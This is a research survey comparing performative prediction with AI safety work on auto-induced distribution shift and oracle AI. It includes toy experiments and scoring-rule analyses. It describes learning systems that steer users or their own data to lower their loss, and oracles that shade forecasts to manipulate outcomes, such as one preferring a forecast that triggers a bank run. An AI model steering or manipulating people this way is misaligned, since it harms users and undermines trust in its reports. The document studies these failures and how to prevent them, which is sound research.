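Krueger and colleagues also looked for earlier research on the phenomenon itself, and wrote that they were "far from the first to study it". One of their examples is a medical model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Their risk was low only because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, the prediction would become false. Krueger and colleagues cited no earlier work from lending or policing, where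 fairness researchers had been studying similar loops for several years.

### What two zeros can support

The two papers don't cite each other, but this is weak evidence of a gap. The newest preprints on both lists date from January and February 2020, so the authors were probably writing at about the same time. Perdomo and colleagues could have added a reference when they revised their paper in 2021, but authors don't always update their discussion of related work when they revise.

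Older papers are a better test. *Strategic Classification* had been public since 2015, *Runaway Feedback Loops* since 2017 and *Delayed Impact* since 2018, so Krueger and colleagues had time to find all three. On the safety side, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been public since 2016. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, is about AI systems that only answer questions. Krueger and colleagues cite it for self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a prediction that an asset's price will rise, which drives the price up. Perdomo and colleagues open with another self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a bank expects a borrower to default, charges more interest and so makes default more likely.

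Even so, the absence of any one paper from a reference list means little. Krueger and colleagues do not cite *Concrete Problems* either, although it is among the best-known papers in their field.

In 2020, only 0.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's set were about AI safety. If Perdomo and colleagues had drawn their 42 references at random from a literature with that proportion of safety papers, they would have cited 0.2 safety papers on average, and none about four times in five. Citing none is therefore what one would expect from machine learning researchers with no special reason to read about safety, and it is notable here only because Perdomo and colleagues' subject gave them such a reason.

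Nor do the zeros show that cross-citation is extremely rare. Suppose each reference has the same chance p of crossing to the other literature. The chance of seeing none in n references is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For 42 references, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 7%, and for 64 references, when p is about 5%, so the data are compatible with rates below those levels. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests because references are not independent. An author who finds one paper on strategic classification will probably find several more through it.

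The papers are also a poor sample of their fields. They were chosen because they resemble each other but come from different communities, which makes a gap more likely to turn up. Both date from the start of research on performative prediction, so they cannot show whether researchers in the two fields later found each other's work. A survey published in 2025 or 2026 would be more informative, since it would aim to cover the subject and its writers would have had several years to find the earlier research.

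The count shows only that, in 2020, two groups wrote about closely related phenomena without citing the relevant research in each other's field, even though some of it was several years old. It does not show how common such omissions are in either field.

### A study that would settle the matter

A full study would need many more papers, chosen by someone other than the person testing for a gap. They could come from existing surveys. For fairness, Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and sorted them by the part of the decision process that the loop affects. Gohar and colleagues sorted the literature on long-term fairness by problem setting, including delayed impact and performative prediction. The safety papers could come from the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues and from more recent surveys. The study should count the surveys' own reference lists separately, because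 a literature missing from a survey is stronger evidence of a gap than one missing from a research paper.

The study should choose papers by the process they describe, not by the name they give it. For example, when a bank raises its interest rate and so makes default more likely, Perdomo and colleagues call this performativity, Pagan and colleagues call it an outcome feedback loop, and in Krueger and colleagues' terms it would be auto-induced distributional shift. A keyword search for any one of these names could miss most of the research that uses the others. The study should also record which name each safety survey uses, because that name determines which papers its readers will find when they search.

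#### Finding the citations

A citation database would supply most of the references, but its records would need checking. Laufer and colleagues used two, Semantic Scholar's open research corpus and AMiner, and found both incomplete, so they ran their analysis on each to see whether the results agreed. Incomplete data are especially harmful in a study of missing citations, because a citation the database failed to record looks the same as one that was never made. Researchers doing the count could compare a random sample of database records with the printed reference lists to estimate how many citations the database lacks. They would also have to merge the preprint and published versions of each paper and keep the earliest date.

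Two people should then label the cited works independently, without seeing which paper cites them. They should also read the passage around each cross-field citation, because a result used in a proof is stronger evidence of exchange than a name in a long list of related topics.

#### An expected rate

The hardest part is deciding how many citations there should be. Roytburg and Miller's null models could be adapted to citations by keeping each paper's number of references and shuffling which earlier papers it cites. But this would give only the citation rate expected by chance, not the rate that shared problems would produce.

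Matched pairs of papers come closer to that. Each pair consists of an earlier and a later paper, which raters who do not know the hypothesis have judged to be about similar problems. The study would sort the pairs into classes by how similar the papers are, how many years separate them, and how often other authors cite the earlier one. Within each class k, it would find the share pₖ of same-field pairs in which the later paper cites the earlier. If the class contains nₖ cross-field pairs, the expected number of cross-field citations is

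E = Σ pₖnₖ,

and the size of the gap is the observed number divided by E.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 cross-field pairs of very similar papers and 5,000 pairs of moderately similar ones. If same-field pairs cite each other 4% of the time when they are very similar and 0.5% when they are moderately similar, we would expect 40 + 25 = 65 citations across the fields. A count of 13 would mean that papers cite across the fields a fifth as often as equally similar papers cite each other within a field, while a count of 60 would mean there is almost no gap.

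Pairs of papers from the same field may set too high a standard for citation between fields, because researchers everywhere cite their own colleagues more than outsiders. The study should include a third field for comparison. Economics would suit research on fairness over time, since both study how people respond to incentives. If fairness researchers cite comparable economics papers much more often than comparable safety papers, the gap is specific to safety. If they cite both equally rarely, the gap may just reflect ordinary specialisation. The study should count fairness papers' citations of safety papers separately from safety papers' citations of fairness papers.

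#### Forum posts and conversations

Counting conference papers and preprints would still miss part of the safety literature. Silva and Oduro, drawing on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. Much of its discussion takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may not reflect this discussion. A safety researcher may have explained performative prediction in a post on one of these sites years before anyone cited it in a safety paper.

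The study should collect links from forum posts to research papers, and links or references from papers to the posts. It should report these separately from formal citations, since adding a link in a post takes less effort and no reviewer asks for it. Comparing the dates would show whether an idea reached the forums before the published literature.

Some influence doesn't show up in reference lists. Krueger and colleagues thank the AI safety teams at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, for extensive feedback on their ideas, but readers can't tell from the reference list what those teams suggested reading. Researchers could send authors a short questionnaire about missing references, similar to the one Teplitskiy and colleagues sent about the references that papers did include. For each closely related paper they did not cite, authors would say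 whether they knew of it at the time and, if so, why they left it out.

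## Performative prediction and auto-induced distribution shift

The two 2020 papers with no shared references both begin with a learning system that changes its own future data. Perdomo and colleagues asked where such a system settles if its owner keeps retraining it, and Krueger and colleagues asked when it will start to exploit its influence. The questions are related, because the model that Perdomo and colleagues define as optimal counts as a failure in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

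### Stable models and optimal models

A standard learning algorithm looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped the assumption that the source is fixed. They introduced a distribution map, written D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D, then the loss that its owner will actually experience is

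PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

They called this the performative risk. The model affects this risk both by making the predictions and by shaping the data used to test them.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)). Retraining on that data therefore gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ), the risk of a model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

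A stable model can look better than it is. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025), a survey of the field, compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. Another model might do much better after deployment, but the current data can't show this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's stability can be checked using only the data it produces. Checking that the model is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

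Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the basic framework also has no memory, so the population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a strong simplification for lending, where a borrower who defaulted under last year's model still has a damaged credit score this year. Later researchers have added memory to the framework.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example is a biased coin. A feature X, which is either 1 or −1, affects the chance of heads, and so does the forecast. The model forecasts a chance of ½ + θX, and the true chance is

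½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the base effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the performative effect. Suppose that both are 0.2. A model with θ = 0 always forecasts 50%, but when X = 1 the coin comes up heads 70% of the time. With squared error as the loss, the best fit to these data is a forecast of 70%, so retraining gives θ = 0.20. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 74%, and its owner has to retrain again.

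| Deployed θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance of heads | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.248 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.2496 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ. The process stops moving when θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

At this point the forecasts are exactly right, but they don't have the lowest possible loss. The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts, the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, and the randomness of the coin itself. If we write q = μ + εθ for the true effect of the feature, the performative risk is

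PR(θ) = (θ − q)² + (¼ − q²) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ = 0, so

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.333.

When X = 1, the optimal model forecasts 83.3%, almost seven percentage points above the true chance of 76.7%. Its expected loss is still lower than that of the stable model, whose forecasts are correct (0.1833 versus 0.1875). The exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

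In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) analysed this trade-off in a more general model of yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes move towards the forecast, as with a placebo effect, minimising performative risk favours forecasts that are too extreme and pushes the outcomes towards certainty. When outcomes move away from the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road because of a congestion warning, it favours forecasts that are too close to 50%.

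Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later gave names to the two ways of reducing the loss. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the first term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new model fits the existing data worse. Steering, which here means changing the coin, lowers the loss by 0.0111. This more than offsets the increase and accounts for all of the improvement.

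### When retraining settles

In the coin example, retraining gets very close to the stable point within four rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens in general if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions here is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
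- Strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point changes. The gradient tells a learning algorithm which way to adjust the parameters.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the sensitivity is less than the strong convexity divided by the smoothness:

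ε < γ/β.

The proof follows one round of retraining. Two different models produce data that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. New models fitted to those two datasets differ by at most β/γ times the difference in the data. One round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

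For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1 and the factor is 0.2. The distance from the stable point falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002, which exactly matches the theorem's bound.

Perdomo and colleagues also gave examples showing that retraining may not converge if any one of the three conditions is not met. Ordinary convexity is not enough because the loss can be nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

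They also proved a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the coin example L_z is 1, provided that forecasts stay between 0% and 100%. The theorem then allows a distance of up to 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. When people respond only weakly to a model, its owner can therefore retrain in the usual way and end up near the optimum. The guarantee is less useful for a large platform whose rankings largely determine what people click on.

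### Incentives that a learner may never find

Krueger and colleagues started from a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easy to predict. The researchers used the term "auto-induced distribution shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and the predicted collision doesn't happen. But the recommender's designers wanted better predictions of their existing users, and the accuracy score doesn't show which method the system used.

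Whether a system will use this opportunity depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguished several common meanings of "incentive". An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough training and capacity, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, memorising the test questions would improve any model's score, so that incentive is present, but developers hide it by keeping the questions out of training.

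Developers may hide an incentive without knowing it exists, and a later change to the training method can reveal it even if the objective stays the same. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to check whether this happens.

#### The supervised test

In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both are zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner's guess for B is above 0.5, A will be zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lets the learner predict A without error in the next round. If A and B both have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected loss of 2 per round, while one that always guesses zero for A and just above 0.5 for B has a loss of about 1.25.

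The intended behaviour is to guess zero. Ordinary gradient descent did this because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, without accounting for how a high guess for B makes the next round easier.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to guess high for B gets an easier A and scores well, so it is more likely to spread through the population. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

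#### The prisoner's dilemma test

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did in the last round and what it does now:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should maximize only the current reward. Defecting is therefore the correct behaviour in this test, and an agent that cooperates fails because it has learned to give up current reward for future reward.

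Again, the basic learners almost always passed, but learners under population-based training often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and shorter intervals give the method more chances to copy it.

One explanation is that population-based training optimizes over a longer horizon than the learners do. But the agents also failed when copying took place after every step, which removes that longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggested that the method also responds to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round, so it tends to receive better rewards. An agent that switches to defecting gains half a point at first, but if it keeps defecting, it soon scores −½ and falls behind the agents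 that still cooperate.

They tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer learning algorithm that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total included reward from more than one step, which supports the explanation about looking ahead.

To test the correlation explanation, they used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. They gave future rewards no weight and used no outer algorithm. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so the agent would correctly defect. But an agent that nearly always repeats its last move mostly receives the rewards for cooperating after cooperating and for defecting after defecting, which can make cooperating look as good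 as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time.

The one-in-three figure depends on a setup described in the paper's appendix. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of being punished for defecting twice in a row, and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the correlation is enough to cause a failure, but it doesn't estimate how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

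#### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the same environment and keep switching places. If one learner sacrifices reward now to improve the next round, another learner gets the benefit. Population-based training selects learners by their relative scores, so a learner that makes this sacrifice is less likely to be copied.

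Context swapping brought failures close to the baseline in both tests, and in every run it stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. It worked less well when small populations copied one another very often. When ten learners copied one another after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system chose an article to put at the top of a user's page. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. The system tried to predict which article the user would click on.

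The simulation's rules made the user population shift under every system, and after a few hundred steps one type of user usually dominated. The experiment tested whether population-based training would make this shift larger, and it did. Users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The predictions also became more accurate.

A better recommender might change its users more simply because it shows them more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy, and more only above it. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive. If that holds elsewhere, tests on weak systems could miss the problem. However, a crude simulation with invented users can't show where the threshold would lie for a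 real platform. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than each user's interests.

In the recommender, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift under population-based training, and under ordinary training it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the environment had stayed much alike in the two earlier tests, but each copy of the recommender soon had its own users with their own interests, so a learner moved to another copy had to predict different people.

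### Which work came first

Perdomo and colleagues submitted their preprint, *Performative Prediction*, on 16 February 2020, and Krueger and colleagues submitted their AI safety preprint on 19 September. But Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already presented the main idea of the safety research in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a 2019 ICLR workshop on safe machine learning. Krueger's recorded talk is dated 6 May 2019, nine months before the *Performative Prediction* preprint. Two days after the talk, Paolo Bova (2019) presented the workshop paper to a reading group at Cambridge, using the example of a system that predicts when someone will want coffee and learns to wake the person up so that the prediction comes true.

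The workshop abstract already describes a simple test environment, an effect of meta-learning (learning how to learn, for example through population-based training) and a way to reduce that effect. It does not use the term "auto-induced". It also describes meta-learning as creating a hidden incentive, whereas the 2020 paper describes it as revealing an incentive that was already present.

Neither group can have originally taken the idea from the other's preprint, since the workshop paper came first and Perdomo and colleagues built on economics and strategic classification. But each group had time to find the other's work. The workshop paper was public for nine months before the Berkeley preprint, though workshop papers are easy to miss. The Berkeley preprint was public for seven months before Krueger and colleagues submitted the longer version of their paper.

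### One distinction, judged in opposite ways

Perdomo and colleagues' definitions fit the two safety tests almost exactly. In the supervised test, the best guesses for any given round are zero for both A and B, whatever the learner did before. This is therefore the only performatively stable answer, and retraining reaches it in one round. Performative risk is lowest when the guess for B is just beyond 0.5, as long as A's variance is more than 0.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is stable and cooperating is optimal. A learner therefore passes either test by staying at the stable point rather than moving towards the optimum.

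The two groups judged this move differently. Performative prediction researchers usually regard the optimum as the better target. Kehrenberg and colleagues call it "typically more desirable" because it has the lowest risk, and describe the stable point as easier to find. Krueger and colleagues do not consider a lower loss an improvement if the system achieved it by changing people in a way its designers did not intend. Either view can be right, depending on whether the loss captures everything that matters. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out wants its predictions to lead to extra help and so turn out false. A news site can have a low loss because its readers have become extreme and therefore predictable.

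| | Perdomo and colleagues | Krueger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes the data | Deployment of a predictive model | Any behaviour of a learning system |
| Main question | Where does retraining settle? | Will the learner exploit the change? |
| Main method | Theorems | Small experiments |
| Lower loss through changed data | Part of the optimum | A failure, if the designers did not intend it |
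| What was missing | Which training methods lead a learner to steer | Conditions for convergence, and a measure of how strongly the data respond |

Both groups started from the same phenomenon, a learner that changes its own data, and each gave it a name. They did not duplicate each other's results. Only Perdomo and colleagues proved a convergence theorem, and only Krueger and colleagues studied how a change of training method might reveal an incentive.

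The results also complement each other. With the Berkeley definitions, Krueger and colleagues could have described a failure as a move from the stable point towards the optimum, and measured how far a learner had gone. They could also have seen that the Berkeley bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models does not apply to their supervised test. There, moving the guess for B from just below 0.5 to just above it removes all the randomness in A, and no finite sensitivity ε allows such a jump.

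Researchers in performative prediction could also have learned from the safety experiments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that search for the optimum by trying variations of a model, observing the loss after deployment and keeping the ones that work. Population-based training does much the same when it copies learners that score well on data they have influenced. A company that chooses among models by their results after deployment could therefore begin to steer its users without deciding to.

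Perdomo and colleagues knew they could recast their problem as reinforcement learning, the setting of much safety research, but thought that framework was too general to keep the structure that made the problem tractable. Their choice was reasonable for proving theorems, but it drew attention away from agents that plan over several rounds, where the incentive to steer is easiest to see.

Tsoy and colleagues, working on performative prediction, later studied a question close to that of Krueger and colleagues. In one version of their model, people respond to a forecast only in the next round. A forecaster who cares only about the current round therefore has no reason to distort anything, but one who also cares about the next round does.

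Suppose that an outcome has a 70% chance, and that its chance in the next round will be the average of 70% and the current forecast. A forecaster who considers only the current round will forecast 70%, and the chance will stay at 70%. One who gives the next round 90% as much weight as the current one will forecast about 82%. That forecast is less accurate now, but it raises the next round's chance to about 76%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The supervised test involves the same sacrifice of current accuracy, but here a formula gives its size. The paper's related work section discusses research on long-term fairness, but not Krueger and colleagues.

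### Strong feedback and language models

The Berkeley convergence theorem applies when a model has limited influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when the influence is strong. Hardt's model assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the predictions at all. For a video platform, this part might be the quality of each video, while the rest of its viewing time comes from how prominently the platform displays it. If s is the stable signal and h is the deployed model's prediction, the average outcome is

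a·s + b·h,

where a and b are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. The coin has the same form, with a signal and a feedback strength of 0.2 each.

Plain retraining converges only if b is between −1 and 1. If a = 1 and b = 2, the platform's own predictions count for twice as much as quality, and retraining makes the predictions grow without limit unless the model starts at the stable point, −s. That point ranks every video in reverse order of quality. It is self-consistent because the best videos do badly when the platform ranks them last.

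Hardt showed that regularization can prevent this. Regularization is a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, each round of retraining gives

new prediction = (a·s + b·h)/(1 + δ).

If δ = 4, the predictions in the example converge to s/3. They are too small, but they put the videos in the right order. The gap between the predictions and s/3 shrinks by 60% each round, however poor the first model was. Hardt concludes that retraining can recover the ranking even when the model affects outcomes far more than quality does.

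This depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also analysed unequal feedback, and under the formulas it can change the order. With the same penalty, a video with quality 1 and feedback 2 gets a prediction of 1/3, or 0.33. A video with quality 0.9 and feedback 3 gets 0.9/2, or 0.45, and ranks above it. If the items were people and feedback were stronger for one group, retraining could converge and still rank that group wrongly.

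Hardt applied the same approach to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. In each round, a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is new text from a fixed, high-quality source. If P* is the distribution of words in that source and Pₜ is the model's distribution after t rounds, then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

When 90% of the text is generated, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds. The error still approaches zero if the share of new text shrinks each round, provided the shares add up to infinity. With no new text, the model does not change.

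Convergence is far slower if developers keep all the old generated text and add to it. The error after t rounds is then roughly proportional to t^(−r), where r is the share of real text in each addition. If r is 10%, the model still converges in theory, but cutting the error to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds, more than anyone will ever run.

These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Other researchers have found that a model repeatedly trained on generated text can lose part of the range of the original data, a problem known as "model collapse". Hardt's equations leave out the sampling errors that can cause this loss.

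They also assume a source that the model does not affect. Krueger and colleagues' recommender has no such source, because each article permanently changes its readers' interests and leaves no fixed taste for retraining to recover. Hardt's analysis also does not cover developers who choose the next model by how well earlier ones performed after deployment. Retraining in Hardt's sense only fits the model to the latest data, but that kind of selection, like population-based training, can also reward steering.

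## Self-fulfilling forecasts and oracle AI

AI safety researchers also reached the problem of self-fulfilling predictions through oracle AI, a proposal to make powerful AI safe by building systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. They hoped such a system could be very capable without pursuing goals of its own. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), eight years before the first paper on performative prediction.

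People act on forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, but depositors would much prefer 10%. If the AI can work out how readers will respond, it also chooses how likely the run will be when it chooses its forecast.

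### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper on oracles proposed a way to avoid this. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the oracle earns a score only when that happens. A hidden answer can't influence anything, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

The drawback is that the oracle then describes a world in which nobody has read its forecast. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that this premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. Suppose the coin from the previous section comes up heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle would answer 70%, and publishing that answer would raise the chance of heads to 74%.

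*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about a machine trained only to predict. Readers argued over whether it would start making self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) thought it would not by default. The machine might model itself as one more object in the world, but it would not have access to its own forecast before making it.

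In the discussion below that post, Demski described a person who asks the machine what they are going to do and then often does it. Each prediction makes the person slightly more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and the process settles on forecasts that come true even though neither the person nor the machine was seeking them. This is repeated retraining, though Demski did not use the term. The post appeared four months before Perdomo and colleagues' preprint, which proved when such a process settles. Demski also recognized that it might never settle, and that a machine searching for self-fulfilling forecasts would raise a further problem because it could choose which one to make true.

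### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule awards points to a forecaster once the outcome is known. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who states probability p receives

S = 1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rule is strictly proper if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.79 points for saying so, but only 0.78 for saying 60% or 80%. The logarithmic rule, which awards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use it, with the sign reversed, to train language models.

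A strictly proper rule therefore seems a natural objective for an oracle, but it guarantees honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. If the true chance is q, an honest forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.75 for an even chance, 0.91 for a 90% chance and 1 for a certainty. Forecasters who can influence the event can raise their expected score by making the event easier to predict.

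In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.91, while 60% scores 0.76. The quadratic rule therefore favours the two extremes and scores a probable run as highly as a probable escape. The Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper, includes a worse rule, which amounts to deducting a point from the quadratic score whenever the event doesn't happen. The deduction is the same whatever the forecast, so the rule is still strictly proper. But the honest 90% forecast now scores 0.81 and the honest 10% forecast scores 0.01, so an oracle maximising this score would prefer the run.

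### Why the best-scoring forecast exaggerates

One might hope to avoid this by asking only questions that have a single self-consistent answer. The coin is such a case. When its feature X is 1, a published forecast p gives heads a chance of q = 0.6 + 0.2p, and only a forecast of 75% comes true. As in the previous section, the forecaster loses points for inaccuracy and for the coin's randomness, so the expected score is

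1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

| Forecast | True chance of heads | Lost to inaccuracy | Lost to randomness | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.8060 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.0016 | 0.1824 | 0.8160 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.8167 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.0144 | 0.1716 | 0.8140 |

The honest report is 75%, because it matches what the forecaster will believe after making it. The score-maximising report is 83.3%, although the true chance given that report is only 76.7%. The honest report is the stable model of the previous section and the score-maximising report is the optimal model, since the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error.

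For the quadratic rule and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' general condition for the best report reduces to

p − q = α(p − ½),

where α is the amount by which the true chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. For the coin, 0.2 × 0.333 gives the exaggeration of 0.067. A best report between 0% and 100% is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence or the honest answer happens to be 50%.

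Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. They also showed that when responses are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and best-scoring.

The errors can be large even when the influence is modest. When α is 0.25, the quadratic rule can reward a report that is 12.5 percentage points off, and the logarithmic rule one about 5 points off. These figures assume that the true probability changes linearly with the forecast and that the forecaster knows exactly how. A real system would have to learn this relationship and might get it wrong.

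For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the coin forecast within one percentage point of the truth, such a rule must penalise a small mistake about 28 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half. To keep it within a tenth of a point, the ratio must be about 300 trillion. An AI trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever mistakes were penalised lightly. They also proved that every rule with this guarantee has such exponential differences, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

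### How the authors found performative prediction

The forum post treated all this as a problem about oracles. Two of its authors, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, worked on it in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They discussed Armstrong's proposals, research on markets that inform decisions, and a branch of philosophy about rational belief. They knew of no earlier work on whether oracles would have an incentive to give self-consistent forecasts and asked readers to suggest any.

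In a later note on the first post, Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues thanked Alex Pan for leading them to performative prediction and added that most of their results had analogues there. By 28 January 2023, just under three years after Perdomo and colleagues' preprint, they had begun to use that literature. Their second post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), adopted its concept of performative stability and its analysis of retraining.

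A stop-gradient makes a training algorithm treat some quantity as fixed. Here the algorithm adjusts the forecast to fit the outcomes but ignores the forecast's effect on them. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this leads to honest forecasts, because a forecast is performatively stable under a strictly proper rule exactly when it is self-consistent. For the coin, this training would settle at 75%, whereas reinforcement learning that compares the scores of different published forecasts would tend towards 83.3%.

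They warned that developers could undo the protection by searching for the learning algorithm with the best total score, and cited Krueger and colleagues' experiments on this danger. Their post therefore draws on both 2020 papers that had not cited each other.

The 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, presented at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, compares the two approaches in detail. Performative prediction research usually takes a loss function as given and looks for a model that does well on it. Oesterheld and colleagues instead asked which scoring rule to choose to get honest answers. They could also measure dishonesty directly, as the distance between the stated and true probabilities. This measure has no counterpart in the general theory, where a model's parameters need not be probabilities.

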